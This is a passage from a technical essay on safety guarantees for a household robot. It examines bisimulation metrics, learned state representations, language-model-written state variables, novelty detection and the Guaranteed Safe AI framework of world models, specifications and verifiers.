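A state's value, meaning the lowest discounted future cost from that state, is Lipschitz under this metric with L = 1. The proof is by induction over the same rounds. Before the first round, all values and distances are zero, so the claim holds. Suppose it still holds after n rounds. Moving probability from u to v then changes the expected future cost by at most d(u, v) per unit moved, so for any action, the expected future costs from s and s′ differ by at most W. After multiplying by γ and adding the difference in immediate cost, the total costs of that action from s and s′ differ by at most the new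 distance. The values of the best actions can't differ by more than the largest difference for any single action, so the claim also holds after n + 1 rounds.

A simple chain of states shows how the metric behaves. A robot starts k steps from a trap and moves one step closer each time, and entering the trap costs 1. The metric compares the robot's state with a safe state, where it would stay forever at no cost. The distance between them is 1 when the robot is one step from the trap. At two steps, the immediate costs are equal and the next states are 1 apart, so the distance is 0.9. In general, the distance is 0.9^(k−1), which is 0.39 at ten steps and 0.00003 at a hundred.

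The trap is at distance zero from the safe state, because the robot has already received the penalty and nothing more happens. To give the two states different positions in the metric, an engineer has to apply the penalty at every step in the trap. The trap is then at distance 10 from the safe state, and a state k steps before the trap is at distance 10 · 0.9^k.

Adding an action that lets the robot turn back doesn't change the distance, because the formula uses the worst action, but the lowest future cost falls to zero. The metric is then overcautious for a robot that would turn back, though the guarantee remains sound.

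### What drops out, and what doesn't

The formula contains only costs, probabilities and γ, so recording positions in millimetres or temperature as its inverse doesn't change any distance. Adding air pressure as a variable doesn't either, as long as it affects neither the costs nor anything that influences them. Luo, Ni and colleagues prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) that the exact metric puts two observations at distance zero if they differ only in irrelevant noise of this kind.

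The proof assumes that each observation determines the underlying state, which isn't true for the two buckets. If the robot doesn't record what the buckets contain, it represents water and bleach as the same state, with a single averaged chance of chlorine gas. The bisimulation metric therefore removes errors caused by irrelevant variables but not those caused by missing ones.

The unit of time also affects the distance, through γ. Suppose the trap is ten seconds away. With one-second steps, it is ten steps away and the distance is 0.39. With steps of a tenth of a second, it is a hundred steps away and the distance is 0.00003. The engineer has to change γ to about 0.99 per step to keep the distance nearly the same.

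*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines the distance without a discount, as the outcome of a game in which one player looks for differences between two states and the other tries to match them. In the chain, a single penalty for entering the trap gives a distance of 1 at every k, so a state a million steps from the trap has the same distance as one next to it. If the penalty applies at every step, the distance is infinite.

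Zurek and colleagues prove that distances are finite under several conditions. One of their results, for a one-directional version of the metric, requires among other things that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. A trap that the agent could have avoided but can't leave breaks this condition, so the result doesn't cover the kind of catastrophe that matters most here.

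### Learning the distance from experience

Ferns and colleagues assume a "fixed, known" decision process. To find that a state is one step from the trap, the program needs the probability of entering the trap and the penalty for doing so, which are what the agent was trying to learn safely. Like the metric built from the safety value itself, this metric therefore helps only when somebody already knows the answer.

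Suppose the robot estimates the costs from its own records instead. If it has never had an accident, every recorded cost is zero. Setting every distance between states to zero then satisfies the formula, and the certified region is the whole house, including the bucket of bleach. Avoiding this requires records of some earlier sign of danger, such as near misses or a measured margin.

Computation time is another obstacle. The original algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take more than 10,000 times as long. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) speeds up the calculation but leaves learning from data to future work.

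*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) introduced a way to learn approximate state similarity for continuous states. It uses a simpler metric that compares only the actions the agent's current policy would take. In the chain, if the policy always turns back before the trap, this metric assigns every state on the way to the trap a distance of zero from safety. That distance is correct for the policy, but it doesn't reflect what a single wrong step would do.

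Later methods train a neural network to turn observations into lists of numbers. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual training goal, which is to make the distance between two lists match the bisimulation distance between the two states. The match is never exact. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) quotes an older bound for grouping similar states, in which an error of σ in distance allows an error of 2σ/(1 − γ) in value. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the allowed error in value is 2, which is twice the cost of the trap, so the bound is vacuous. The paper derives tighter bounds, but they too concern a process whose costs someone can sample.

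Luo and colleagues tested five such methods on simulated robots in 370 combinations of task and noise. The exact distances were practically impossible to compute for these tasks, so the team measured how well each network ignored noise. Their denoising factor compares the average distance between two random observations with the average distance between two observations of the same state under different noise. It is the difference of these averages divided by their sum, so a network that ignores noise perfectly scores 1. If random pairs are 3 apart on average and matching pairs are 1 apart, the factor is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

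Training on the metric alone removed some noise, but less than training the network to predict its own next output. Adding the metric to that prediction task generally didn't improve the results. Two methods that don't use a metric performed well throughout, and one widely used metric method came last in the main comparison.

The study provides only limited evidence about safety. The denoising factor does not depend on the overall scale of the distances, so a good score doesn't make a threshold of 0.1 meaningful. The factor is also an average over random pairs of states, so a network that merged water with bleach but separated everything else would still score close to 1.

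### Descriptions written by a language model

The robot might get its variables from a system that already contains information about bleach. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked the language model GPT-4 to write state variables. They gave it a description of the task and of each existing variable, and it wrote code that calculated new variables from the old ones, as well as code for an additional reward. They then trained agents briefly with several versions of the code, gave GPT-4 the resulting scores and the Lipschitz constant of the reward for each variable, and asked for improvements.

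In one maze, the new variable was the distance from the agent to its target. For a simulated four-legged robot, switching to the new variables lowered the Lipschitz constant of the reward from 560.2 to 168.1. Across five simulated movement tasks, the full method earned 29% more reward than the same learning algorithm without it. With the new variables but not the additional reward, the gain was 24%.

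The drop in the Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret because each constant uses Euclidean distance in its own set of variables. Multiplying all the original variables by 3.33 would also lower the constant from 560.2 to 168.1, without adding any information. Appending variables, even random numbers, can't raise the constant, because it never brings two states closer together. Both constants are also estimates from samples, so the true ones may be higher. The gain in reward is better evidence that the new variables were useful, but reward measures performance, and the study made no claim about avoiding harm.

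GPT-4 could use only variables that the robot already had. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation and add that nothing guarantees better variables. They also describe a 2023 system by Chen, Xiao and Hsu that comes closer to what the household robot needs, in which a language model tracks the important objects in a home and adds to their attributes as the robot works. A language model can learn from its training that acid and bleach are dangerous together, so it might add "contents of the bucket" before any accident.

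The robot would still have to identify the contents, and its old records would have no entry for them. If a program enters "water" in those records, they keep their old meaning, which may be wrong. If it marks the contents as unknown and treats unknown as far from everything, the robot has to ask again about every bucket it has ever handled. Each new attribute also needs a weight, which must be at least 1/L for a yes-or-no attribute that can make the difference between safety and death.

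*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts from the same recursive bisimulation formula to compare the behaviour of agents that run on language models. The formula still requires a reward and a distribution of next states.

### Recognizing the unfamiliar

A robot may not need a full distance measure if it can recognize when something is new, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is still an open problem. In 2025, Luo and colleagues tested trained networks on backgrounds they had never seen. All the methods struggled when the backgrounds were still photographs, even though the simulated robot and its task were unchanged. These networks weren't detectors, but a detector that relied on their distances would have the same weakness.

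A detector would have to miss very few unfamiliar situations. Suppose the robot meets 1,000 of them a year, and acting alone in each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the detector misses 5% of them, the robot acts alone 50 times, and the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 40%. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand requires a detector that misses only one situation in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 unfamiliar situations without a single miss. These would also have to resemble the situations the robot will meet, and testers have no list of those to work from.

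### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different basis for guarantees, a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

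For the household robot, the specification might require chlorine to stay below a set concentration in every room. The world model would include the chemistry and the possible contents of the bucket. Before the robot adds the limescale remover, the verifier checks the result for each possible liquid. The check fails for bleach, so the robot has to read the label or ask. This doesn't require anyone to define a distance between water and bleach. Reachability analysis already works this way when it checks whether a car could hit a wall.

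The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of that world. Accurate models of systems such as the human body don't exist, and neither do the detailed measurements needed to use them. If the model omits bleach from the possible contents, an action can be proved safe even though it produces the gas.

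Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being complete. It can allow a range of outcomes where knowledge is lacking, and engineers can model a single task before attempting a whole house. This answer is convincing for a machine with a fixed set of parts, but in an open-ended world the range has to include the effects of substances nobody thought of. A model in which an unknown liquid may do anything meets that requirement, but then the verifier blocks every action near an unlabelled bottle. A model that allows only a short list of possibilities misses hazards. Choosing the state variables involves much the same trade-off.

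The specification raises a similar dispute. A limit on chlorine doesn't cover carbon monoxide, and nobody can write down every cause of harm. Supporters answer that a specification can name the injury instead of the cause, and that it needs to cover only serious harm, not everything people value. "No one in the house stops breathing" is shorter than a list of gases, but the world model then has to predict what each gas does to a person, so the difficulty moves from the specification to the model.

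Measuring the accuracy of the world model can also reintroduce a distance. Asadi and colleagues compare three ways to measure the error of a model that predicts random moves of slightly the wrong size. Suppose the robot moves 1.00 m left or right at random, and the model predicts 1.01 m. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how two distributions differ, is infinite. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the predicted and actual positions never coincide. Only the Kantorovich distance, which is 0.01 m, shows that the model is nearly right, and calculating it requires a distance between states.

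As with the simulated drone, the choice of distance measure affects how fast the bound on such errors grows. In a grid where a wall can stop one robot while its neighbour moves on, a single step can double the distance between them. The bound from Asadi and colleagues then allows an error of 1 cm per step to grow to about 10 m in ten steps.

The world model could replace the metric altogether only if it predicted a set of possible outcomes that always included the real one. Changing units doesn't affect whether the set includes the real outcome. Known physical laws can supply such sets even for new objects. A robot that moves a 1 kg object at no more than 0.5 m/s gives it at most 0.125 J of kinetic energy, whatever the object is. This limit doesn't cover energy stored in a battery or gas canister, so the model would need separate limits for those.

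The robot would also need a safe response for when its observations contradict the model. Stopping is safe if the robot is carrying a cup, but not if it is carrying a pan of burning oil. The robot would have to detect the contradiction before the harm occurs. In the bleach example, a gas sensor would reveal the mistake only after the robot had poured in the acid.
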